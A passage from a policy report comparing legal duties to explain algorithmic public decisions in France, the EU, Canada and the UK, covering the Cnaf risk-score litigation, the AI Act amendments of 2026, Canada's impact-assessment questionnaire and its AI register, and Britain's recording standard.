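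The Council set three more limits on fully automated decisions. The authority may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. If the person objects, the authority must reconsider the decision without relying solely on the algorithm. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision. A French ministry that pleaded secrecy about how its system works would therefore have to put an official back into the process, whereas Spain's energy ministry could keep the code of its discount software closed and go on refusing people automatically.

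All these limits apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This gives authorities a reason to have somebody sign each decision, even if that person seldom disagrees with the program.

### Parcoursup

French school-leavers have applied for higher education through the national platform Parcoursup since 2018. Each course ranks its own applicants, and many use a spreadsheet-like tool that combines marks and other items using weights teachers choose. Parliament exempted these local tools from the general duties. An institution satisfies the law if it tells applicants that they may ask for the criteria and for the academic reasons behind the decision on their own application. The stated aim was to keep the admission panels' deliberations secret.

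Some senators disagreed. In an amendment to the 2018 bill, reproduced in the Sénat's *Aperçu de l'amendement* (2022), they argued that if a ranking algorithm led an institution to accept or reject files that nobody had examined, there was no reason to exempt the institution from giving notice, explaining the decision or publishing the rules. The argument is strong because a panel cannot have deliberated about a file it has not examined.

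The students' union UNEF asked universities for their local algorithms. In June 2019 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, held that only applicants could obtain this information, and only about their own cases. UNEF then challenged the exemption before the Constitutional Council, which ruled on 3 April 2020. The Council recognised for the first time that the constitution protects access to administrative documents. It accepted the secrecy of deliberations as a legitimate reason for limiting that access, partly because the law did not allow institutions to decide by algorithm alone. But it held that the limit would go too far if outsiders could learn nothing even after admissions had ended. Each institution must therefore publish, once the procedure is over, the criteria it used and how far it used an algorithm.

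UNEF won less than it had asked for. A university can comply by reporting that it used software to pre-rank applicants by their marks in mathematics and French, without giving the weights. An applicant who was rejected in May and reads the report in autumn cannot use it for her own application. Pupils in England had a similar problem in 2020, when they received the grading formula on the same day as their grades. The report mainly helps next year's applicants and researchers who want to compare courses.

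### The family benefits risk score

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) heads the network of local offices that pay French family, housing and minimum-income benefits. It calculates a risk score for each recipient, and the offices use the scores to choose whom to check. Fifteen organisations asked Cnaf to stop. It did not reply, which counted as a refusal from 16 September 2024, and a month later they asked the Conseil d'État to annul that refusal. La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case, describes these steps in its pleadings.

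Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that Cnaf published the source code of its current model on 15 January, after previously refusing to release the code in use. The group welcomed this but said transparency alone was not enough. It gave the court an internal Cnaf study from 2025 in which, it says, Cnaf recognised that the algorithm has discriminatory effects. The trade union federation Solidaires says that France's rights ombudswoman, the Défenseure des droits, also confirmed discrimination in her observations to the judges. The study may matter more to the case than the code, because the code shows which factors count, but evidence of discrimination requires results for real households.

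The published code also belonged to a different model. The challenged refusal dates from 2024, when Cnaf still used its 2018 model, which it replaced in the same month it published the code. On 28 January 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) formally requested the old version under the access rules in the code on public administration, and in February it told the court that Cnaf had not yet answered. The organisations expected a public hearing that spring, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026).

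In *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF*, Cnaf (2026) says that it can combine effective checks with openness and ethics. In 2025 it adopted a charter on the use of data and set up an ethics committee, whose minutes are public. The October minutes (Cnaf, 2025) describe how the new scores work. Since March 2025 the state has filled in much of the income declaration for recipients, who can report a mistake. Such reports are rare and usually wrong. A household that twice reported its income as at least €150 lower than the pre-filled figure was 2.9 times as likely to belong to the group that the model is meant to find. Cnaf therefore built a second model to take the reform into account. As a result, someone who corrects a real error in the state's figures may raise their own risk score, and is unlikely to guess that this could happen.

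### Evidence on compliance

The Cnaf dispute suggests that large agencies sometimes publish only after someone sues them, and other signs support this. Etalab was still explaining the 2016 duties to officials in June 2020, weeks before the nullity rule took effect. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, the member of parliament Paula Forteza later asked the health and solidarity minister how Cnaf was implementing the notice.

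Between June 2022 and August 2024, French courts handed down at least 163 judgments that dealt with the article of the code that contains the right to an explanation. Requests and notices therefore do lead to litigation, but this count does not measure how often authorities answer properly without it. Some claimants will have added the missing notice as an extra argument in a dispute about something else.

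Poland has no such duty. *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making* (Szot, 2025) cites a 2023 report by the national audit office, which found that the government bodies it audited lacked full technical documentation of their algorithms and had no mechanisms for verifying that these worked correctly. An authority in that position could not give the four items on Etalab's list even if it wanted to. Part of the work of explaining decisions is therefore documenting the system, which the authority needs to do for its own checks anyway.

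### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and national laws that contain suitable safeguards. Public authorities normally rely on the exception for national laws. The regulation also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

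This right is narrower than the French one, because it covers only personal data and, at first sight, only decisions made without human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice widened it on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

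The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the loan applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company. SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not owe her one because it had taken no decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

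The case concerned two companies and a loan, but the same reasoning could apply to an agency that calculates a risk score and leaves the next step to its local offices. Cnaf's advisers discussed this in a working group in November 2025, and the minutes record a "real risk" that judges will treat the score as an automated decision if they consider it decisive, even though a person takes part (Cnaf, 2025). The group also expected Cnaf to find it hard to avoid a debate about choosing households at random instead.

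Much depends on how the offices use the scores. If an office can make 1,000 checks a month and takes the 1,000 highest scores, the score determines who is checked, even if an official signs the list. If staff read 5,000 files and choose 1,000 for their own reasons, the score is one of several considerations. Cnaf could still argue that a check is only an investigation and does not significantly affect anyone until it leads to a cut in benefits. That argument is weaker for households that are checked repeatedly or have to produce months of documents to keep their income.

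If the claimants won on this point, the French rules on fully automated decisions would presumably also apply to the score. Cnaf's decisions would then be void without a notice, and it could not invoke secrecy about how the score works while relying on the score alone.

### What an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain on 27 February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. The judges held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. Telling her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complicated formula or a detailed description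 of every step would not.

In the nursery example, one sentence would be enough to meet this standard, that the mother would have got a place with a second sibling on record or three more months of waiting. Cnaf's scores are harder to explain. From January 2026 until March 2027, Cnaf calculates each score from two models, one that includes the pre-filled declarations and one that does not, and weights them by time. If the weights follow the two years for which it can reclaim overpayments, the newer model counts for 18 of 24 months, or 75%, in September 2026. A household that scores 0.2 on the newer model and 0.6 on the older one would then have a combined score of 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.3. A useful explanation would have to include which facts raised each figure and what would have lowered it, but the household does not need to know the formula for the weights.

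An explanation of this type shows how different inputs would change the result, but does not examine the model's parameters. It would tell a farmer that a smaller barn would have passed, but not why the modellers chose one transfer factor over another. The Dutch duty to publish the nitrogen model's assumptions covers that choice. Szot reports that some scholars similarly consider the GDPR's right to an explanation illusory and would prefer a "right to reasonable inferences", which would let people scrutinise the quality of the data and the logic.

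The judges in the Austrian case also rejected a national rule that, as a general rule, denied access wherever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. In a dispute like the one over Houston's teacher ratings, a European judge could examine the software company's formula in private and release what the teachers needed to check their scores. The person still has to trust someone else's reading of the part that stays secret, and the judge may need an expert to understand that part.

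The GDPR also has stronger penalties than the French code. *Décisions automatisées*, by the French data protection authority (CNIL), announces a fine of almost €825 million on the ride-hailing company Uber. French law does not allow the CNIL to fine the state, so a ministry risks orders, publicity and annulled decisions instead. A proposal to amend the GDPR, which would reword Article 22 among other changes, was still waiting for the member states' governments in July 2026. They had postponed a vote because they disagreed about its content (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

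### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. A system can fall into this category if its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, admitting students, policing and migration control. A public authority that uses a listed system has three duties related to transparency.

Under the EU's AI Act, a public authority must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment describes how and how often the authority will use the system, who is likely to be affected, which harms could follow, who will supervise it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The authority sends the result to the national supervisor. It must also register the use in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment.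 The public can read the database, except for a closed section on policing, migration and border control. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Unlike the GDPR, it covers decisions in which an official plays a full part.

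All this was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force a week earlier and changed the timetable.

| Duty | Date in the amended Act | Systems already in use and not significantly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the effect on rights | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030 |
| Registration of public uses | 2 August 2026 on paper, but see below | 2 August 2030 |
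| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 on paper, but see below | 2 August 2030 |

The postponement covers three parts of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems: the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and users, which include the assessment. The articles on registration and explanation are outside that chapter, so they kept their original date. But both apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. If an authority refused someone a benefit with the help of an AI system in autumn 2026, that person could cite the article on explanation, and the authority could reply that no system on the list was legally high-risk yet. The authority's argument is probably the stronger one, although it makes the earlier date pointless.

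The last column matters more for most people. An authority that installs a system before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design has until August 2030 to comply. The extension also covers further copies of the same type and model. This gives authorities a reason to buy early and leave the design unchanged, even where a redesign would make the system fairer.

The legislators justified the delay mainly by the burden of compliance. The technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their supervisors, and applying the duties on time would have raised costs too much. They also allowed authorities to reuse parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires, and told the Commission's AI Office to write a questionnaire for this. That seems a sensible way to reduce the work, since the two assessments largely overlap.

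Another saving leaves outsiders with less information. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the high-risk list, for instance because the system only does preparatory work. The provider still has to register the system, but the amendments removed the short summary of its reasons from the public entry. The supervisor can ask for the full assessment, but a journalist or a claimants' group will see only the conclusion and the exemption the provider relied on. Kastanas and Pavlidis had already criticised the exemption as one-sided, because a listed system can drop out of the high-risk category if the stakes are low, while an unlisted system with severe effects does not automatically enter it.

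### Which calculations count as AI

The Act covers a system only if it is "AI", defined as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers, from the input it receives, how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It may adapt after deployment but does not have to. Inference is the key criterion, and the Act's introductory recitals state that the definition should not cover systems that automatically carry out rules defined solely by people.

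A rule-based benefit check such as Spain's BOSCO is very likely not AI, because it applies conditions that programmers wrote and derives no method of its own, even though it decides directly on an essential benefit. The widow it wrongly refused would therefore get no explanation under the Act. The boundary is less clear for larger programs built from coded knowledge, because the 2026 regulation lists "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" among the technologies that inspection bodies may have to assess. A program that combines hundreds of legal rules to infer a conclusion that nobody had written into it might count as AI.

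A physical simulation such as the Dutch nitrogen model calculates how a plume spreads from equations that scientists have chosen. Its predictions influence decisions, but its method comes from physics and was not inferred from the input. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI also exclude simulations that use machine learning only to speed up the calculation or to estimate a parameter for an established physical model. Even if a court classified the nitrogen model as AI, environmental permits are not on the list of high-risk uses.

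Risk scores are a borderline case. If analysts estimate the weights from past cases, the system has derived its method from data, as the definition describes. But the guidelines mention linear and logistic regression, two standard ways of estimating weights, among the established methods that can fall outside the definition. An authority with a simple score could try to use this passage to argue that its score falls outside too, though it would be odd if people had fewer rights when the model was cruder.

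European Union legislators acknowledged that systems outside the Act's high-risk category can still cause harm. The 2026 regulation gives the example of eligibility and risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, whose bias can restrict people's rights. It lets authorities process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for that bias, but states that they are not obliged to look for it.

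The French code covers more of the calculations that authorities use than the other two laws do, because it applies to algorithmic processing, which need not involve artificial intelligence or be fully automated. This includes benefit checks in France and, most likely, simulations on which an authority bases a permit, even if the applicant is a company. The code has also been in force longer.

### A minimum standard and the caseload

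Szot, who teaches law in Lublin, proposes a minimum standard that courts could apply under the existing Polish code of administrative procedure. The authority would put an "Algorithm Card" in the case file with the system's purpose, input data, general logic, version number and error rate. A checklist would set out what the authority has to disclose before the decision, in its reasons and on appeal. The person concerned would learn which factors had the greatest effect on the decision, and the court would also see quality measurements and possible biases.

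Szot would also shift the burden of proof to the authority. At present the individual has to show that the result is wrong without knowing how the authority arrived at it, a problem familiar to people who received Robodebt letters. The authority would instead have to show that the system was lawful, suited to the case and reliable, and the standard of proof would rise with the degree of automation. Judges would ask whether using the tool was justified, whether the data were correct and complete, and whether the decision followed logically from the output, without inspecting the code. If the file contained no card or equivalent, they would treat this as a serious procedural defect.

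Much of this is practical, especially the version number, which would have saved the Cnaf claimants from arguing about a model the agency had already replaced. The error rate would also be useful, because an outsider can understand it without following the method. But a card describes the system and would be the same in every file, so it would not have shown the mother in the nursery example that one of her children was missing. To show that, the standard needs either the French requirement to apply the weights to the person's own situation or the Court of Justice's test of what would have changed the result. Szot's proposed amendment to the code would also require the card only for systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, so it would exclude most rule-based systems and physical simulations and be subject to the same delay until 2027 or 2030.

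The main practical objection is the caseload. Cnaf reports that its offices made 29.2 million checks in 2025 and detected €508.8 million of fraud, an average of about €17 per check. Spending ten minutes explaining each check would take almost 4.9 million hours a year, the work of about 3,000 full-time staff. That would be hard for a benefits agency to justify, and the money would come out of the same public budget as the benefits.

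The objection is decisive against writing individual reasons for everyone, but much weaker against the French arrangement, in which every decision comes with a short standard notice and the authority explains the calculation only to people who ask. If one person in a thousand asked and each answer took an hour, Cnaf would need about 18 staff. In addition, many of the 29.2 million checks are automatic comparisons of records that change nothing for the recipient, so there is no decision to explain.

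Software can further reduce the work of explaining decisions. For a points system or an income limit, it can print the figures it has already used, as it could have done in the Robodebt notices. A risk score with dozens of estimated weights takes more work to explain, because somebody has to turn the weights into reasons that a claimant can follow. The agency may also fear that the claimant will use those reasons to avoid the next check. Explanations are therefore easiest to produce for rule-based systems, which the AI Act mostly leaves out.

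## Canada's impact assessments and federal AI register

Since April 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to publish an impact assessment before a new automated system starts to influence decisions about people. This duty comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is not an Act of Parliament but a binding policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration. The European Union has postponed a similar duty until December 2027, and its AI Act leaves out some rule-based systems that the directive covers.

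### Which decisions the directive covers

The directive applies to administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include decisions about permits, benefits, entry to Canada, whether to approve a medicine and whether to investigate someone's conduct. Businesses and federal employees have the same safeguards as members of the public.

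A system falls under the directive if it contributes to such a decision at any stage, even if an officer makes the final choice. Producing a score, a recommendation or a summary of the applicant's file is enough. The French dispute over whether a risk score counts as a decision would matter much less in Canada, because the guide expressly includes systems that score clients.

Under the guide, software counts if it assists or replaces human judgement, whether it uses machine learning or rules that officials wrote from experience. Software that only automates a calculation or applies a straightforward legal condition, such as a minimum age of 18, does not count.

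This distinction would be hard to apply to some of the systems that failed elsewhere. Spain's BOSCO applied conditions from a decree, so a Canadian department could argue that similar software was exempt. But BOSCO went wrong where programmers had to interpret the decree, which takes judgement. Robodebt's division by 26 was only a calculation, but it replaced officers who had read the files, so the directive would probably have covered it. A simulation model that an officer consults about a permit also assists judgement, but the department could cite the exemption for calculations as a reason not to assess it.

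Some exemptions apply regardless of the type of software. The directive covers about 97 institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency. National security systems are exempt, although the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them, for instance by using them for a different group of people. Routine maintenance does not count. Research is exempt too, but a pilot that affects real applicants is not.

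### Duties before and after a decision

The Treasury Board last amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives the wording officials proposed for this amendment. The adopted text numbers some sections differently, so details may have changed. *Policy Summer Reading List*, by the advertising trade body IAB Canada, confirms that the adopted text includes public explanations, monitoring for bias and effects on human rights, and duties on recourse and documentation.

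Under the proposal, departments must tell people in plain language, before a decision, that an automated system will make or assist with it. They must also publish a general explanation of the system's role, input data and criteria, and the results of any audits. For systems at level II or above on a four-level impact scale, a person who is refused a benefit or service also receives an explanation of their own result, including the main factors, such as the scoring or weights, and how officers used the output. Departments must provide this explanation without being asked, whereas in France the person has to request it.

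Before launching a system, a department must test its data and model for accuracy and bias. After launch, it must monitor outcomes, record complaints and staff overrides, and use these records to correct problems. The Australian department that ran Robodebt, by contrast, corrected only individual cases. The directive creates no new right of appeal, but departments must tell people how to challenge a decision. Under the proposal, these routes should also be timely, effective and easy to use.

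In peer review, the department consults a qualified outside expert and publishes the review or a summary of it. The expert may be an academic, an official from another federal institution or a paid contractor. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires reviewers to hold a security clearance or be able to get one. Because the department chooses the reviewer, the process need not involve anyone with a motive to find fault, unlike the NICE appraisal, where the drug companies had a strong motive to do so.

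The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to release custom source code that the government owned, with exceptions for secret data and for anything exempt from disclosure under the Access to Information Act. The 2024 proposal dropped that requirement. It kept the government's right to test company-owned software and to let outside auditors examine it, a right that could have helped the teachers in Houston.

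### The questionnaire and its score

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Each answer has a point value, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the maximum score for each area of risk.

| Area of risk | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, such as the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 | 13% |
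| System, such as who built it | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm, such as whether it can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact on people, the economy and the environment | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data, such as the use of personal information | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The raw impact score is the number of risk points as a percentage of the maximum, 169. Safeguards are worth up to 75 points: 10 for consulting people and 65 for measures such as audit trails, bias checks and a process for complaints. If a department earns at least 60 of these points (80%), the tool deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing.

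Suppose a system for sorting benefit claims collects 98 of 169 risk points. Its raw score is 58%, which is level III. With 60 safeguard points, the department may deduct 15% of 98, or 14.7 points, which leaves 83.3 points, or 49%, and lowers the system to level II. (If the rule meant 15 percentage points instead, the result would be 43%, also level II.) With 59 safeguard points, the system would stay in level III.

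The next table shows what depends on the level, according to the 2024 proposal.

| | Level I, little or no impact (0–25%) | Level II, moderate (26–50%) | Level III, high (51–75%) | Level IV, very high (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Explanation to a person refused | General, published | Individual | Individual | Individual |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
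| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical, repeated | Technical, repeated |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

At level II, the claims system keeps its peer reviewer and individual explanations, but it may now refuse people without a human decision, and a less senior official can approve it. The credit rewards departments for building safeguards early, and a well-monitored system probably does less harm. But credit for some safeguards removes another, the requirement for a human decision. An audit trail helps to trace a wrong refusal, but it doesn't make the refusal less serious for the claimant. A department could also reach 60 points without consulting anyone, by earning 60 of the 65 points for other measures.

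The credit changes a system's level only if its raw score is just above a boundary. It moves systems with a raw score between 51% and 58% from level III to level II, and those between 76% and 88% from level IV to level III. Systems with a raw score above 88% stay at level IV whatever safeguards they have.

The weights could also give a program that does serious harm a lower level than the harm warrants if the program is simple and uses little personal data. A system with the maximum of 52 points for its impact and none for anything else would score 31% and land in level II, though in practice it would collect points in other areas too. The Arkansas home-care formula, for example, would have earned points for health data and for its effect on people's wellbeing, but perhaps few for its algorithm.

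Teams that do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. If the claims team had no safeguard credit and could not answer questions worth 14 of its 98 points, its score would fall from 58% to 50%, and the system would drop to level II. This could easily happen with software from an outside supplier. The rule does some good at the start of a project, when teams have good reason not to know many of the answers. Departments must repeat the assessment just before the system goes into use, but the same rule applies then. A cautious scoring rule would give unknown answers the highest score, as the English emissions test does when it assumes the worst case.

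### What an assessment tells a person affected by it

One published example is the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for the ATIP Online Request Service, which people use to request documents and their own personal information from federal institutions. Its introduction refers to the "proposed" directive and to about 57 questions, so it seems to date from before the directive took effect. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat later expanded the questionnaire to 85 questions, and the current version has 106.

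A person who uses the service can learn that the department has assessed it, its impact level, and how officials answered questions about the process, the data and the design. This can help her ask better questions. For example, if the entry describes a kind of data she never supplied, she can ask where the department got it.

The entry describes the service in general, so she would need the record of her own case to learn how the system handled her request or whether it made a mistake, such as sending it to the wrong office. The questionnaire is also mostly about procedures. For example, a department may report that it has a process for checking whether data are representative, but that answer does not show how often the system is wrong. The general explanation in the 2024 proposal would fill part of this gap, because it would have to include the results of reviews and audits.

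The published assessment also comes late. Departments complete a first version at the start of the design phase but are only required to publish the second, which they finish before the system goes into use. By then they have usually chosen the software and paid for much of it, so an outsider who objects to the basic idea has little chance of changing it.

### How many systems have an assessment

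Researchers at the Starling Centre at Western University in Ontario keep a list of automated tools used by Canadian governments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 4% of 303 tools, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment. Some of the other 291 may be exempt because they are too old for the directive or have nothing to do with administrative decisions. A person who looks for the assessment of a particular tool will therefore usually find nothing, and will not know whether the department was exempt or had not complied.

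The directive requires a review every two years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which staff wrote for consultations in 2022, assesses the directive and proposes amendments. In the autumn of 2024, the Secretariat sought feedback on further changes through its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

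Departments have several lawful ways to avoid or delay an assessment. They can keep using a system from before 2020 without changing it much, treat a project as research, or conclude that the software applies only simple legal rules. In each case the department makes the first judgement about its own system. Departments can also ask a government review board for an exception if they give a reason and two senior officials approve the request. It is unclear from this how many departments deliberately evaded the duty, and some probably did not realise that a spreadsheet or scoring tool was covered.

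Canada's penalties are weaker than those in France, where a missing notice makes a fully automated decision void. The 2023 Canadian text mentions only measures against institutions and officials under the Financial Administration Act. The 2024 proposal dropped that section and relied on reporting instead, although general rules on compliance with government policy would presumably still apply. Before a system starts, the department would send the Secretariat a signed-off summary of how it meets the requirements, and the Secretariat would publish an annual overview. This should at least make it harder for a department to forget the assessment, since officials outside the department would expect the summary.

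Assessments take staff time, though neither the questionnaire nor the directive includes an estimate of how much. The Secretariat recommends a team with expertise in the service, the data and the software. Departments must also consult lawyers, arrange translation into both official languages and, from level II, pay or persuade an expert to review the system. This is a small part of the budget for a system that handles millions of claims, but for a tool that a small office uses a few hundred times a year, it could be a good reason not to automate, or not to disclose the tool.

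### The register of November 2025

In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems across the federal administration. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes it as a "minimum viable product", an early version with basic content for gathering feedback. Officials compiled it from existing material, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and documents released after access-to-information requests. This must have taken much less work than asking every department to fill in a new form, but the register could only be as complete as those sources.

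The register has 409 entries from 42 institutions, although the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Each entry gives the system's name, a short description, main users, developer, status, data sources and expected results. It also records whether the system uses personal information and whether the department notifies users.

The register and the directive cover different sets of systems. The tax agency is exempt from the directive, but the register lists one of its systems, which searches billions of past records for fraudulent transactions. Conversely, a rule-based system that assists an officer's judgement needs an assessment but may not count as AI. A person cannot find out from either source alone whether software influenced a decision about her.

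Das and three colleagues at the University of Toronto analysed all the entries. They counted the answers in the structured fields, then coded the descriptions using a framework for public-sector algorithms that covers staff discretion, office procedures and the algorithm itself. One researcher did the first coding and discussed it with the others until they agreed. They did not measure how consistently different people would apply the codes, and they studied only the register's text, not the systems. Their counts are therefore more reliable than their interpretation of what the descriptions leave out.

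About 86% of the systems in the register are for government employees. Of all the systems, 44% were still in development and 39% were in use. About 21% use personal information, and 24% of entries give no details about their data. Departments developed 43% of the systems themselves and outside suppliers developed 38%, with Microsoft supplying 46 systems. Many are chatbots, translation tools or search tools that make no decisions about anyone.

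The 86% figure can mislead, because a tool for employees can still have a large effect on the public. The border agency's Fuzzy Search helps officers flag travellers and goods as high-risk, and it draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the matches. If officers repeatedly stopped a traveller because her name resembles someone else's, she could learn from the register that the tool exists, but not whether an officer has to check a match before acting on it.

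The study found similar gaps elsewhere. Few entries explain how staff are trained or how they should recognise a mistake, and few systems have a completed impact assessment. Some descriptions call a system a pilot or an experiment, others stress its accuracy, and many do not mention possible errors. Immigration officers have used a tool called Chinook to process visa, study permit and work permit applications, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. An applicant who searches the register for "Chinook" will not find it, though it may be listed under another name.

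The researchers conclude from these gaps that the register presents AI as reliable equipment rather than as part of decisions that people can contest, and that it gives "visibility without contestability". The second conclusion is convincing, since a person cannot challenge a result with a two-sentence description of the software. The first is less certain. The register has no field for training, error rates or human review, and officials compiled it from documents with other purposes, so an entry may omit these facts because nobody asked for them. That would be easier to fix than a government-wide habit of leaving them out. The next version will be a better test of the first conclusion.

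### Proposals for the next version

The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, also treats the first version as a rough starting point. She points out that it serves both officials, who could use it to avoid buying or building the same tool twice, and journalists, lawyers and researchers, who want to know where the government uses AI. The data came as downloadable files, which suit researchers but not someone with a question about their own application, so she recommends a searchable website as well.

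Her most useful suggestion is probably to link each entry to the system's impact assessment, privacy assessment and any other published review. Where a document is not public, the entry could at least show whether it exists and when the department last updated it. This would take little extra work, because departments already have to produce most of these documents. It would also expose missing assessments. Readers now have to search for an assessment elsewhere on the government's open data portal, and if they find nothing, they cannot tell why. A blank field beside a system that scores benefit claims would lead them to ask why the assessment is missing.

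Scassa would also like the register to show whether and at what point a person oversees each system, and which specific data it uses, since "case files" is vague. She asks whether the systems reduce backlogs, save money or generate complaints, but she warns against overloading the register and would mostly link to reports published elsewhere. Complaint figures would be especially useful to outsiders, who can understand a sudden rise in complaints without knowing how the software works.

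An official who uses generative AI once to translate an email probably need not report it, but Scassa thinks an agency that routinely uses it to summarise evidence should, and might also need an impact assessment. She accepts that some cybersecurity and national security systems should stay out of the register, but thinks openness about facial recognition and predictive policing is clearly in the public interest. Departments will also need to update their entries on a fixed schedule, because an outdated description is of little use to someone contesting a recent decision.

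The consultation closed on 31 March 2026. The Government of Canada had announced that it would use the responses to develop an improved register, which would replace the first version and be updated regularly.

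## Algorithm registers and the work of keeping them

Canadian officials compiled their AI register from documents that departments already had. In Britain, the team that runs a tool has to write a new record about it on a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), and the government publishes the records online. This takes more work but should tell readers more than a two-sentence description would. Both countries are in a minority. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require public bodies to disclose their own algorithmic systems.

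### Which British tools need a record

The UK government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 and made it compulsory for central government in February 2024, through policy rather than an Act of Parliament. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out which bodies it covers. Seventeen large departments had to comply first, followed by the other departments and those arm's-length bodies (agencies that ministers do not run directly) that serve the public. Local councils may publish records but do not have to.

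A tool needs a record if it significantly influences a decision that affects the public, or if it interacts with the public directly. Software that only scores or sorts cases can need one. The same program may need a record in one office but not in another. Archivists who use software to turn old handwriting into text need not register it, but a department that uses the same software to read application forms must, because it may misread some people's handwriting more often than others'.

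Most simulation models fall outside the duty. The policy excludes models that support general policy, such as forecasts of flood risk or road use, and leaves these to the AQuA Book. It includes QCOVID because that model directly influenced the shielding list. A simulation would therefore probably need a record when an authority uses it to decide a single permit, even if it needs none when ministers use it to plan. The spreadsheet that set the loans in the West Coast rail contest would probably have needed one too, because it affected particular companies.

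Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives examples of published records. One covers the supercomputer the Met Office uses to run its weather forecasts. Another covers a score that vehicle inspectors use to choose which garages to visit. A third covers a tool the energy department uses to pay rebates on energy bills automatically. Recipients do not have to apply, whereas Spain's electricity discount requires an application.

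### What a record contains and who clears it

Tier 1 of a record describes the tool in a few sentences for the general public. Tier 2, written for journalists, campaigners and other public bodies, covers the tool's owner and supplier, the alternatives the team considered, the role of staff, the appeal route, the model's performance and data, the risks and any impact assessments.

The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), uses the example of an invented council that allocates school places by software. The council reports about 3,000 allocations a year and a saving of four weeks' work for five employees. It says that staff can override the software and that parents have two weeks to appeal. It also says that the software's estimate of a child's travel time may not match the real journey, and lets parents look up the estimate before they apply. This is probably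 the most useful part for parents, because they can compare the estimate with their own walk to the school.

Each central department names a contact person, who has to find all the tools that need a record. A lead official for each tool then collects information from the staff who use it, the data scientists and any supplier. Lawyers, data ethics specialists, press officers and senior managers may all have to approve the text. The Government Digital Service, which runs the standard, then checks that the record is complete and readable. The guidance describes this check as "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself", so nobody outside the department has to check the model or the claims about it.

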